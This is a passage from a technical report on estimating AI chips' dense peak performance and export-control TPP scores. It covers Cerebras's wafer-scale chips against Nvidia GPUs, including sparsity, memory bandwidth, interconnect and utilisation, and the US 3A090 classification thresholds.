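The word "yield" can lead readers to deduct a chip's spare cores twice. *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* (Cutress, 2021) reports "100% Yield" in its headline for Cerebras's previous chip, the WSE-2, meaning that every wafer can become a product. Cerebras's 93% figure is the share of each wafer that it enables. The 900,000 cores in the WSE-3's specification already exclude the spares, so multiplying that number by 93% deducts them again.

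## Working out peak performance from published figures

After settling the unit and the number of enabled cores, an analyst still needs the chip's speed. Manufacturers publish speeds for several number formats, often assuming that the chip can skip much of the work, and some never publish a dense figure, which assumes no skipping. For the WSE-3, using the advertised speed makes the export-control score eight times too high.

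### The TPP formula

The technical notes to export entry 3A090, printed in the Federal Register in 2023, define the score as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the integrated circuit

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Most of the arithmetic in neural networks consists of this operation.

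The formula contains a 2 because data sheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A data-sheet speed in FLOP/s already includes that 2, so the score is the speed in teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) multiplied by the bit length. Applying the 2 again would double the score.

The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. An H100 can multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products to a 32-bit running total, and this counts as a 16-bit operation. Multiplying a 16-bit number by a 4-bit number would also count as a 16-bit operation.

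Processors can usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, and the formula offsets this by multiplying speed by bit length. A chip scores 4,800 whether it performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. An earlier US formula did not offset the difference. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), it overstated some computers' scientific capability by up to a factor of two because exporters had to include operations on short numbers.

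If a chip gets different scores at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. If it can process both sparse and dense data, only the dense speed counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept this wording when it reissued the entry in February 2025. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers exports to China, uses the same definition.

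### Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell

Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, but a footnote limits this figure to sparse data, which contains many zeros. Nvidia's method requires at least two zeros in every group of four weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The chip multiplies only the other two, which doubles its peak speed. The peak speed on dense data is half the advertised figure, or 989.4 teraFLOP/s.

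Multiplying the H100's dense 16-bit speed of 989.4 teraFLOP/s by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,830. The score is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the dense speed doubles while the bit length halves. On 64-bit numbers the H100 reaches only 67 teraFLOP/s, for a score of about 4,290. This doesn't change the chip's TPP, which is the highest of the scores.

The H100's peak speed is 1,979 teraFLOP/s for both sparse 16-bit and dense 8-bit operations. A figure of "2 petaFLOP/s" that doesn't specify precision or sparsity could therefore refer to either, and the same ambiguity recurs in Nvidia's later chips.

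The B200 is the standard two-die Blackwell package, and the B300 is a later version with faster 4-bit arithmetic. These are their dense speeds in petaFLOP/s:

| Bit length | B200 speed | B200 TPP | B300 speed | B300 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.25 | 36,000 | 2.25 | 36,000 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 36,000 | 4.5 | 36,000 |
| 4 | 9 | 36,000 | 13.5 | 54,000 |

Each B200 die contributes 18,000. Every row gives the same score for the B200, but the 16-bit row would understate the B300's score by a third. Halving the advertised sparse speed doesn't always give the dense speed, either. Nvidia advertises 18 petaFLOP/s for the B300 on sparse 4-bit data, and half of that is 9, but the dense speed is 13.5.

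### The WSE-2 and WSE-3

For years Cerebras did not publish a FLOP/s figure for its wafers. Gwennap, in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, attributes this to the wafer being slower than leading GPUs per watt and per unit of area, even though it was very fast in total. Gwennap adds that the arithmetic rate matters less for large neural networks, because memory usually limits them.

Cerebras eventually disclosed 7,500 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers for the WSE-2, which gives a TPP of 120,000. ServeTheHome's comparison of the wafers lists a sparse figure of 75 petaFLOP/s for the same chip. That is ten times Cerebras's dense figure, which implies that the chip can skip nine operations in ten.

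When it launched the WSE-3, Cerebras (2024) advertised 125 petaFLOP/s of "peak AI performance". At the eight-to-one ratio that Xie and colleagues report, the dense speed is 15,625 teraFLOP/s. Multiplying this by 16 gives a TPP of 250,000, whereas the advertised speed would give 2,000,000.

Under the technical notes, a chip's peak speed is presumed to be the highest one the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Cerebras's marketing gives only the sparse speed, which can't be used because the score must be based on dense values. An exporter therefore has to calculate the score from the chip's design, and outsiders have to estimate it.

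The estimate of 15.6 petaFLOP/s depends on a ratio that Cerebras does not print beside its rating, so it is worth checking. According to XPU.pub's *Cerebras WSE-3 Targets the Biggest AI Models with Twice WSE-2’s FP16 Performance* (2024), the WSE-3 has twice the 16-bit hardware of the WSE-2 and is otherwise much the same. Doubling the WSE-2's 7.5 petaFLOP/s and allowing for the increase from 850,000 to 900,000 cores gives 15.9 petaFLOP/s, which is close to the estimate.

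Calculating peak performance from the cores gives less consistent results. Lockwood, whose website collects technical notes on AI hardware, lists each WSE-3 core as handling eight 16-bit numbers at once. If each core completes eight multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, the wafer completes 7.2 million, and a speed of 15.6 petaFLOP/s implies a clock of 1.09 GHz. The WSE-2's disclosed speed implies almost the same clock, 1.10 GHz, if its cores handle four numbers at once. But The Next Web's article on the launch of the WSE-3 Turbo lists the ordinary WSE-3's clock as roughly 1.4 GHz, which would mean 20.2 petaFLOP/s and a TPP of about 323,000.

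The reported clock may be wrong, or Cerebras may rate the wafer at a lower clock than it can reach. According to the notes, the score should use the theoretical maximum, so the higher score would be right if the chip does run at 1.4 GHz. The estimate of 250,000 has more support, but the true score could be about 29% higher, which is still a much smaller error than using the sparse speed would cause.

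Lockwood lists 16 simultaneous operations on 8-bit integers, so halving the bit length doubles the speed but doesn't raise the score. XPU.pub noted that Cerebras had not announced support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Nvidia's chips support.

An eightfold error matters most in the total for a whole installation. Cerebras advertised a cluster of 2,048 WSE-3 systems at up to 256 exaFLOP/s. The Next Platform reported the same number but specified that it applied to sparse data. The dense total is 32 exaFLOP/s.

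A US rule of November 2026 restricts exports to data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Reaching that total takes 48 WSE-3s at their dense speed, but a calculation based on the advertised speed would give only six.

### When skipping zeros saves time

If a share s of a workload's multiplications involve a zero, and the chip skips them all without losing any time, then 1 − s of the work remains and the largest possible speedup is 1/(1 − s). The speed doubles if half the multiplications involve a zero. An eightfold speedup requires zeros in 87.5% of them, and the tenfold speedup assumed for the WSE-2 requires 90%.

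Zeros can come from the weights or from the activations, the intermediate results a model computes for each input. Developers can create zero weights by pruning, which removes the connections that contribute least. Which activations are zero depends on the input, and some networks produce many zeros because they replace every negative activation with zero.

Nvidia's hardware can skip zeros only if they follow a fixed pattern, but Cerebras's can skip them wherever they fall. For models too large for the wafer, the WSE-2 receives weights from a separate memory unit called MemoryX. Gwennap explains that the system can remove the zero weights before they reach the cores, so the cores spend no time on them.

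The model still has to contain enough zeros. An ordinary language model has few weights that are exactly zero, and pruning seven-eighths of its weights may make it less accurate. Some of the work may also remain dense. If the chip can skip seven-eighths of the operations in parts of the model that account for 80% of the work, and the other 20% is dense, the remaining work is 0.8/8 + 0.2, or 30% of the original. The speedup is then 3.3 times rather than eight, and smaller if the cores were already waiting for data.

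Cerebras has a reasonable case for counting sparsity. It says its hardware speeds up training by as much as eight times, and its prospectus describes the WSE-3's cores as "optimized for sparse linear algebra". Operations on zeros do not affect the answer, so a chip that skips them produces the same result sooner. A dense rating does not reflect this speedup. A customer with a very sparse model would learn more from a sparse test than from the dense peak.

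A sparse rating depends on how many zeros the manufacturer assumes. Cerebras assumed a tenfold speedup from sparsity for the WSE-2 but an eightfold one for the WSE-3, so its advertised speed rose by only 67% between the two chips while the dense speed doubled. With the tenfold assumption, the WSE-3 would have been rated at 156 petaFLOP/s.

Regulators and forecasters rarely know which models a chip will run, so dense speed is the better basis for their counts. But if developers began training models with seven-eighths of their weights at zero, TPP could understate the WSE-3's performance by up to a factor of eight relative to a chip that cannot skip zeros.

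### The WSE-3 Turbo

Cerebras advertises the WSE-3 Turbo at 250 petaFLOP/s of "AI compute". A footnote to the specifications in StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* identifies this as a sparse 16-bit speed, as does ServeTheHome. In its launch announcement, Cerebras (2026) credits the extra speed to a power supply that delivers twice the power to the wafer, but gives no dense figure.

At a ratio of eight to one, the Turbo has an estimated dense speed of 31.25 petaFLOP/s and an estimated TPP of 500,000. Xie and colleagues report that the Turbo runs at twice the WSE-3's clock speed, so its dense peak should be twice as high, whatever the WSE-3's exact peak is. At 2.8 GHz, the clock speed given in The Next Web's launch article, the Turbo's dense speed would be 40.3 petaFLOP/s and its TPP about 645,000.

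On its product page, Cerebras claims that the Turbo has "56× more compute" than Nvidia's B300. Dividing 250 by 56 gives about 4.5 petaFLOP/s for the B300, which matches Nvidia's 16-bit rating with sparsity. If Cerebras used that rating, both speeds are sparse, but Cerebras assumes that its chip can skip seven operations in eight, while Nvidia assumes one in two. The ratio of the two chips' dense 16-bit speeds is 14.

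The B300's dense 8-bit speed is also 4.5 petaFLOP/s, so Cerebras may have compared a sparse speed with a dense one at a different bit length. The product page does not show the calculation. Either way, the like-for-like 16-bit ratio is 14. The ratio of the two chips' TPPs is only about nine, because the B300 gets its highest score on 4-bit numbers.

Comparisons between the WSE-3 and the H100 vary even more. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras launches 900,000-core 125 PetaFLOPS wafer-scale processor for AI* equated one wafer with about 62 H100s, half the number that Kundu and colleagues' figures imply. The entire difference comes from the H100 speed, which Tom's Hardware took to be twice as high.

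| Comparison | Cerebras speed (petaFLOP/s) | Nvidia speed (petaFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-3 and H100, Kundu and colleagues | 125, sparse | 1, dense | 125 |
| WSE-3 and H100, Tom's Hardware | 125, sparse | 2, sparse 16-bit or dense 8-bit | 62 |
| WSE-3 and H100, both dense 16-bit | 15.6 | 0.99 | 16 |
| WSE-3 Turbo and B300, Cerebras | 250, sparse | 4.5, sparse 16-bit or dense 8-bit | 56 |
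| WSE-3 Turbo and B300, both dense 16-bit | 31 (estimate) | 2.25 | 14 |

### A checklist for published speeds

The speed of a chip is the number of enabled cores, multiplied by the operations each completes per cycle and by the clock rate. Each of an H100's 132 enabled SMs can complete 4,096 dense 16-bit operations per cycle. At 1.83 GHz, that comes to 989 teraFLOP/s, which confirms the dense figure. If a published speed is about twice the calculated one, it probably assumes sparsity or a shorter bit length. An analyst should settle four things before using it:

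1. Precision: find the bit length that goes with the speed. For TPP, calculate the score at every bit length the chip supports and keep the highest. For a comparison between chips, use the same bit length for both.

2. Sparsity: look for a footnote, and use the manufacturer's dense figure if there is one. Otherwise, find the ratio for that particular chip and bit length, and mark the result as an estimate. Nvidia's usual ratio of two to one does not apply to Cerebras, or even to all of Nvidia's own ratings.

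3. Clock and power setting: check which version of the product the speed describes. Nvidia rates the Blackwell packages in its GB200 racks at 2.5 petaFLOP/s on dense 16-bit numbers, compared with 2.25 for the standard B200, so their TPP is 40,000 instead of 36,000. Under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to state the chip's peak power consumption at its maximum TPP and explain any change in its specifications since launch. An independent US laboratory must also confirm the TPP before export.

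4. Enabled cores: match the speed to the exact model. The H100 also comes as a plug-in card with 114 enabled SMs and a lower clock. Its dense 16-bit speed is 756 teraFLOP/s, so its TPP is about 12,100, nearly a quarter below that of the 132-SM version.

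## How interconnects and memory change delivered performance

A thousand H100s and 64 WSE-3s have almost the same peak dense speed, about 1,000 petaFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. The H100s have 80 terabytes of memory in total and the WSE-3s only 2.8, but the WSE-3s can read theirs more than 400 times as fast. Which group gets more done depends on how much data the work moves and how far.

### The roofline

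Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. A processor can't work faster than its arithmetic circuits allow, or faster than its data arrives:

achieved speed ≤ the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this limit the roofline, because its graph rises with intensity, then flattens at the peak speed. It flattens where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. For an H100, with a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 3 terabytes a second, that is about 330 operations per byte. For a WSE-3 it is 0.74, as Xie and colleagues also calculate.

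Generating text for a single user is a low-intensity task. If the model's weights are stored in 8 bits, the processor uses each one-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is 2 operations per byte. An H100, which reads about 3 terabytes per second from memory, can then reach at most 3 × 2 = 6 teraFLOP/s. The WSE-3's memory could supply enough data for 42 petaFLOP/s, which is more than its circuits can perform.

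Multiplying two large matrices has a high intensity because the processor can use each number many times. Two square matrices with n numbers on a side need 2n³ operations. Reading both and writing the result moves 3n² numbers of b bytes each, so the intensity is 2n/(3b). For 16-bit numbers and n = 4,096, that is about 1,365 operations per byte.

| Task | Operations per byte | H100 limit (teraFLOP/s) | WSE-3 limit (teraFLOP/s) | Ratio |
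|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text for one user, 8-bit weights | 2 | 6 | 15,625 | 2,600 |
| Multiplying matrices, n = 4,096 | 1,365 | 989 | 15,625 | 16 |

A language model does both kinds of work. It first reads the whole prompt, applying each weight to thousands of tokens at once (prefill), and then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Serving several users together raises the intensity of decode, because the processor reads each weight once and applies it to each user's next token. With 16-bit weights, the intensity roughly equals the number of users, so an H100 needs about 330 simultaneous users to reach its peak and a WSE-3 needs one. With 32 users, the wafer's theoretical advantage is a factor of 163.

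These are upper limits because they assume that the model fits in memory and that the data is already where the arithmetic circuits need it. A wafer often fails to meet either condition.

### From a core to the edge of the wafer

Each of the WSE-3's 900,000 cores has 48 kilobytes of its own memory, which adds up to 44 gigabytes. Cerebras' *Beyond AI for Wafer Scale Compute* (2020) reports that a core on the first-generation wafer could read 16 bytes from its memory and write 8 on every clock cycle. The WSE-3's memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second is the total across 900,000 private connections like this. A core cannot read its neighbour's memory directly and has to wait for the neighbour to send a message.

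Cores send messages to each other over a grid of links called the mesh. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) puts the mesh's total bandwidth at 220 petabits a second for the WSE-2. The figure usually quoted for the WSE-3 is 214 petabits a second, or about 27 petabytes a second, which is more than the memory bandwidth.

However, the total counts every link separately, and a message that crosses 500 cores uses 500 links. The bandwidth across the middle of the wafer is a better guide to long-distance capacity. If the WSE-2's 850,000 cores form a square, about 920 links cross the middle. Each carries 32 bits in each direction per cycle at 1.1 GHz, so together they carry about 8 terabytes a second, or 0.03% of the advertised total. That is less than the 10 terabytes a second between Blackwell's two dies. It is also less than the tens of terabytes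 a second that He and colleagues give as a rough figure for two dies on one wafer, but their range covers wafer-scale systems in general.

Cerebras compares its mesh with the links between Nvidia's GPUs, but Xie and colleagues say the two are not directly comparable. The mesh's strength is over short distances, where a message reaches the next core in about a nanosecond. The farthest core can be 1,000 steps away, so software for a wafer has to keep data close to the cores that use it.

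Data enters and leaves the wafer through twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet links, which carry 150 gigabytes a second in total. The cores can read all 44 gigabytes of the wafer's memory in about two microseconds, but refilling it through these links takes 0.29 seconds. If the wafer had to fetch a 44-gigabyte model from outside for every token, it would produce about three tokens a second for one user.

| Connection | Terabytes per second |
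|---|---|
| WSE-3 cores to their own memory | 21,000 |
| Between the two dies of a Blackwell | 10 |
| B200 to its HBM | 8 |
| H100 to its HBM | 3 |
| B200 to other GPUs | 1.8 (0.9 each way) |
| H100 to other GPUs | 0.9 (0.45 each way) |
| WSE-3 to anything off the wafer | 0.15 each way |

Nvidia quotes bandwidth for links between GPUs as the sum of both directions, which also matters for legal limits on connection bandwidth. Counted one way, a B200 can send six times as much data per second as a WSE-3, although the wafer is seven times as fast at dense computation. The link between Blackwell's two dies is faster than its memory, so a die loses little speed when its data is in the memory attached to the other die. Links between GPUs are several times slower than memory, so programmers have to plan around them, much as they do on a wafer.

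### Why more links are hard to add

The 150 gigabytes a second works out to 0.17 gigabytes a second per millimetre of the wafer's edge. Xie and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's off-chip connections are 130 times as dense. They attribute the difference to how Cerebras joins the exposure fields.

All 84 fields have the same pattern, so that the wires on one field's eastern edge meet those on its neighbour's western edge. If Cerebras wanted more off-wafer links, it would have to put the circuits for them in every field. In a 12-by-7 grid, only 34 fields touch the edge of the wafer, so the circuits in the other 50 would have nothing to connect to.

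The circuits are also large, at 1 to 3 mm² each, and need a buffer zone because their electrical noise disturbs nearby logic. Each one leaves a hole in the mesh that messages have to go around. Cerebras could print a different pattern in the outer fields, but the factory would have to change masks partway through a wafer and still align the wires across every boundary, which Xie and colleagues consider unfeasible.

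Cerebras is working on optical links in a second wafer bonded on top of the first, which would let data leave through the surface instead of the edge. Heat and aligning the optical fibres are still unsolved problems. In the meantime, the company has doubled the bandwidth without changing the silicon. According to 凤凰网's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026), its CS-4 system, which contains three WSE-3 Turbos, has 7.2 terabits a second of external bandwidth, which works out to 300 gigabytes a second per wafer.

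### When a model outgrows 44 gigabytes

A WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with 22 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes and can hold a model more than six times as large. Better manufacturing is unlikely to close the gap, because memory circuits have almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras's two previous generations of wafer had 18 and 40 gigabytes, and Xie and colleagues report that TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process does not shrink memory cells any further. To fit more memory, Cerebras would have to give up arithmetic circuits or stack the memory on top of the wafer.

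Larger models need several wafers. Cerebras splits the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3 70B across four, each holding a quarter of the layers. A token passes through the wafers in order, and only its activations travel between them, about 16 kilobytes that even a slow link can carry. GPU systems often divide every layer among several processors and combine the results for each one, but a wafer's external links are too slow for that.

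With one user, three of the four wafers are idle at any moment. Keeping all four busy takes at least four requests, each at a different stage. Every request also needs a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far. Llama 3 70B stores 163,840 numbers per token, or 328 kilobytes at 16 bits each. In a sample of about 432,000 requests from coding agents, Xie and colleagues found a median length of 96,300 tokens. The cache for a request of that length occupies 31.6 gigabytes.

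Suppose n wafers serve n such requests. They need 140 gigabytes for the weights and 31.6n for the caches, and they have 44n:

140 + 31.6n ≤ 44n, so n ≥ 11.3

Keeping every stage busy would therefore take twelve wafers, while seven H100s have enough memory for the same model and twelve requests. At about 134,000 tokens per request, each request's cache fills 44 gigabytes. Each added wafer then provides only enough memory for the extra request required to keep it busy, so no number of wafers would be enough.

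Developers can relax this limit. Storing the weights and caches in 8 bits halves their size, and newer models such as DeepSeek V4 compress the cache far more than Llama does. Each extra wafer still adds a delay to every token. In the older CS-3 system, which has one WSE-3, passing data to the next wafer takes about 5 microseconds. Across 24 wafers that adds up to 120 microseconds, which would limit each user to about 8,300 tokens a second even if the arithmetic took no time. The CS-4 cuts the delay per wafer to 2 microseconds, which raises the limit to about 21,000 tokens a second.

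Training can tolerate the slow external link better. MemoryX, Cerebras's external memory unit, sends the weights to the chip one layer at a time, and the cores apply each weight to every token in the batch. The WSE-3's arithmetic takes longer than the transfer when a batch has more than about 104,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 128 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, or 262,000 tokens in total.

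### Measured speeds on wafers and GPUs

In 2020, Cerebras and the US National Energy Technology Laboratory used a first-generation wafer to solve the kind of equations that describe gas flow in a power plant, on a grid of 540 million cells. Each core held a column of 1,500 cells, which filled about 90% of its memory. One iteration took 28 microseconds. Cerebras reported that this was more than 200 times as fast as the laboratory's cluster of conventional processors, which was working on a grid less than half the size.

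The task suited the wafer unusually well. It used each coefficient in only one multiplication, each core exchanged data only with its neighbours for most of the work, and the whole problem fitted on the chip. The two machines also did not do identical work, because the wafer used 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic and the cluster used 64-bit.

The clearest comparison for language models comes from He and colleagues, who ran their own software on a WSE-2 and Nvidia's standard software on one A100, the generation before the H100. TSMC made both chips on 7-nanometre processes. The A100's dense 16-bit peak is 312 teraFLOP/s, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023).

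| Measure | WSE-2 | A100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak dense 16-bit speed | 7,500 teraFLOP/s | 312 teraFLOP/s | 24 |
| Matrix times matrix, n = 32,768 | 34 ms | 282 ms | 8.3 |
| Matrix times vector, n = 32,768 | 0.002 ms | 1.23 ms | 606 |
| Text generation, Llama 3 8B | 2,480 tokens/s | 78 tokens/s | 32 |
| Text generation, Llama 2 13B | 1,848 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s | 39 |

The four measured ratios between the wafer and the A100 range from 8 to 606, and none is close to the ratio of the chips' peak speeds. The main operation in decode is multiplying a matrix by a vector. He and colleagues expected a ratio of 7,000 for this operation from the memory bandwidths alone, but the wafer reaches its arithmetic limit first, so the roofline allows a ratio of only about 4,300 at the wafer's full dense speed. They give three reasons for the shortfall: the cores can't fully overlap reading with calculating,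 those at the edges are underused, and results still have to cross the mesh.

For a whole model, the advantage falls to a factor of between 32 and 39. Each core has little memory, so the software has to divide the layers among regions of the wafer, and the time these regions spend waiting for one another reduces utilisation by a factor of five. At 2,480 tokens a second, the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 40 teraFLOP/s, which is around 0.5% of the wafer's dense peak. The A100 reaches about 0.4% of its dense peak.

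He et al. also report 840 tokens a second for a model with 72 billion parameters, but that model is too large for a WSE-2. They ran some of its layers and scaled up the result, so the figure leaves out the delays between wafers.

In *Characterizing Performance Tradeoffs in Heterogeneous GPU-Wafer-Scale Accelerator Systems*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured a WSE-3 cluster and an A100 cluster separately at Argonne National Laboratory. They then combined the measurements in a simulator to see how the two clusters would work together. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

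The GPUs were faster at prefill, and the wafers were faster at decode. During prefill, many of the wafer's cores waited for the busiest ones, and only a small fraction were more than 90% utilised. In training tests, the wafer needed a batch of about 32 to use nearly all its cores, while GPUs were well occupied with much smaller batches.

The size of the decode advantage is harder to trust. Hu and colleagues report that the wafer completed a step in tens of microseconds. If a step takes one token through the whole model, that is more than 10,000 tokens a second per user. Cerebras claims only 4,400 for the faster CS-4, on a different model. The step may not include everything a real service does, so the study is stronger evidence of which hardware performs better at each stage than of how large the difference is.

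In the simulations, sending prefill to the GPUs and decode to the wafers sometimes produced more than the total output of the two clusters working separately. The best ratio of GPUs to wafers depended on the length of the prompts and answers. A wafer can therefore add more output to a GPU cluster than it would produce alone, if the connection is fast enough. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues calculate that the GPU cluster would have to send at least 150 gigabytes of cache a second, the most a single WSE-3 can receive. Cerebras already offers this arrangement commercially and lets CS-4 customers run prefill on AMD's GPUs.

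### Utilisation in training

Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. This gives a simple way to estimate utilisation from training speed:

utilisation = 6 × parameters × tokens per second ÷ peak dense speed

Zhang and colleagues trained models of several sizes on a WSE-2 and projected how long each would take to process a large dataset. Their 13-billion-parameter model would take 4,939 hours to process 211 million sequences. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, that is 24,300 tokens a second, or 1.9 petaFLOP/s, a utilisation of 25% given the chip's peak of 7.5 petaFLOP/s. The same calculation gives 25% for their models with 6.7 and 20 billion parameters, 21% for 2.7 billion and 16% for 256 million. Including the attention calculations, which this method omits, raises utilisation for the three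 largest models to about 27%.

These results come from short runs on 10,000 samples. A real training run also loses time to failures and restarts, so its average performance would be lower.

*DABench-LLM* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark by several of the researchers behind the Argonne study, appears to contradict this. They measured 327 to 338 teraFLOP/s for small models on a WSE-2 and described this as an efficiency of about 20%, but it is only 4.5% of the usual dense 16-bit peak of 7.5 petaFLOP/s. The 20% figure implies a peak near 1.7 petaFLOP/s, less than a quarter of the usual one. Multiplying 20% by 7.5 petaFLOP/s would therefore overstate the measured speed more than fourfold.

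The models were also a poor fit for the wafer. They had at most about 500 million parameters, and the software loaded the entire model at once, assigning roughly as many cores to moving data as to arithmetic. Beyond 36 layers, setup data took up memory needed for training, and speed fell sharply. Streaming the weights from outside the wafer avoids this limit, but it reduced speed by about 20% in one test.

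Cerebras has published less about absolute utilisation. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), the company's paper on models it trained on a cluster of WSE-2 systems, reports that utilisation stayed within 8% of that of one system on the smallest model. This is good evidence that adding systems wastes little compute, but it doesn't show how much of its peak a single system achieves.

| Source | Chip | Work | Speed per chip (petaFLOP/s) | Share of dense 16-bit peak |
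|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | WSE-2 | Training, 6.7 to 20 billion parameters | 1.9 | 25% |
| Hu and colleagues | WSE-2 | Training, under 500 million parameters | 0.33 | 4.5% |
| He and colleagues | WSE-2 | Matrix multiplication, n = 32,768 | 2.1 | 28% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) | B300 | Training a large model | 0.47 | 21% |

The last row shows that utilisation can also be low on GPUs. The Beam model's developers reached 21% on B300s during steady training, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Their model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which tends to lower utilisation, so comparing these figures with Zhang and colleagues' results isn't a controlled comparison.

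A reasonable estimate is that a WSE-2 achieves 25% of its peak arithmetic speed when training a medium-sized model. That percentage may be too high for the WSE-3, which has twice the arithmetic speed but only 5% more memory bandwidth. If a WSE-3 achieved 25% and an H100 achieved 40%, the wafer would do the training work of 10 H100s instead of the 16 expected from their peak speeds. Estimates of total training compute depend directly on the percentage assumed.

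### Company claims and standard benchmarks

Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* advertises the CS-4 as up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. 凤凰网 connects the claim to a test of the open model GPT-OSS-120B, in which the CS-4 generated more than 4,400 tokens a second for each user. At that ratio, the GPU system would have generated about 150. The ratio is plausible given He and colleagues' results, but it compares speed per user, and a GPU system that is slower for each user may be serving many more users.

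Some comparisons by outsiders also rely on specifications rather than measurements. Kundu and colleagues, for example, find that a rack of two CS-3 systems has 7.8 times the 16-bit performance of a rack of 32 H100s, but that figure again uses the wafer's sparse speed. With dense speeds for both, the racks are almost equal, at 31 petaFLOP/s for the CS-3s and 32 for the H100s.

MLPerf, an industry benchmark with fixed models and rules, is designed to compare different kinds of hardware. None of the measurements above is an MLPerf result. Before relying on them, an analyst should search MLPerf's published results for the exact product and model, and check how many chips each entry used.

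### Choosing a conversion factor

Even among GPUs, the number of H100-equivalents depends on the service. In tests by SemiAnalysis that Xie and colleagues describe, a rack of Nvidia's GB300s had 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user received 40 tokens a second, and 100 times when each user received 120.

The range is much wider for a wafer, so a conversion factor needs to specify the workload. A WSE-3 equals sixteen H100s in peak arithmetic, and about ten is a fair guess for training. For a small model serving a few users very quickly, measurements on older chips suggest a factor in the tens. In that case there may be no equivalent number of H100s, because adding GPUs does little to speed up a single answer.

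Much of Cerebras's future production is meant for this kind of work. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, mainly for fast responses from models that produce long outputs. A forecaster who converts those wafers at sixteen to one will count their arithmetic correctly but leave out their response speed, which is the main reason for buying them.

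Large models and long contexts reverse the advantage. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, serving DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, takes 24 CS-3 systems, which cost as much as five GB300 racks. The wafers would answer each user faster, but the racks could serve far more users at once because they have 100 terabytes of memory in total, compared with about 1 terabyte for the wafers.

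## Testing a chip against limits on performance and performance density

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, far above the US export limit of 4,800, so its area doesn't affect the result. Below 4,800, whether a chip falls under export entry 3A090 also depends on its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in mm² of the chip's logic dies. Only dies with non-planar transistors count toward this area. These transistors stand up from the surface of the silicon, and all leading processes use them. Memory stacks and dies with older, flat transistors normally add nothing to the area.

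The entry has an upper tier, 3A090.a, and a lower tier, 3A090.b. Six steps place any chip:

1. A TPP of 4,800 or more puts the chip in the upper tier, whatever its area or market.
2. A TPP below 1,600 puts it in neither tier.
3. Between those figures, a chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is in neither tier.
4. For the remaining chips, a density of 5.92 or more means the upper tier.
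5. A density from 3.2 up to 5.92 means the lower tier.
6. A density from 1.6 up to 3.2 means the lower tier if the TPP is at least 2,400. Any other chip is in neither.

Nvidia's RTX 4090D, a gaming card for the Chinese market, shows how the third step can change a chip's classification. Its TPP is about 4,700 and its performance density is 7.7. A data-centre chip with those figures would be in the upper tier, but the 4090D is in neither tier because it is a gaming product.

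The rules differ by tier. For China, the 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for licence applications. The January 2026 policy relaxed that presumption for some upper-tier chips. The 2023 rule also created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, under which an exporter notifies the government before shipping. CSET describes this as an expedited licence and found 13 Intel Xeon data-centre processors that appeared to qualify. Chips in neither tier can still fall under a broader entry, 3A991.p, which covers slower processors for anti-terrorism reasons.

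Die area and clock speed are often missing or unclear. CSET could not find the die area of some chips and so could not calculate their performance density. For a single-die chip, the reticle limit can be used to calculate a minimum density, because no ordinary die exceeds 858 mm². A single-die data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 must have a density of at least 2.8, which puts it in at least the lower tier. Makers of conventional processors publish both a base clock and a faster boost clock, so a chip could have a TPP of 1,500 at its base clock and 1,900 at its boost clock, on either side of the 1,600 threshold. CSET uses the all-core boost clock where the maker publishes one, because the rule requires the theoretical maximum.

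The limits date from 2023, but a later rule left some doubt about where they applied. In January 2025 the government moved part of the licence requirement to a different section of the regulations, then decided not to enforce the rule that had moved it. Holland & Knight (2026) report that exporters asked whether the original requirement had survived. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it had on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, even if the company is elsewhere. Morrison Foerster list no changes to the thresholds in the November 2026 rule.

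### Why density matters

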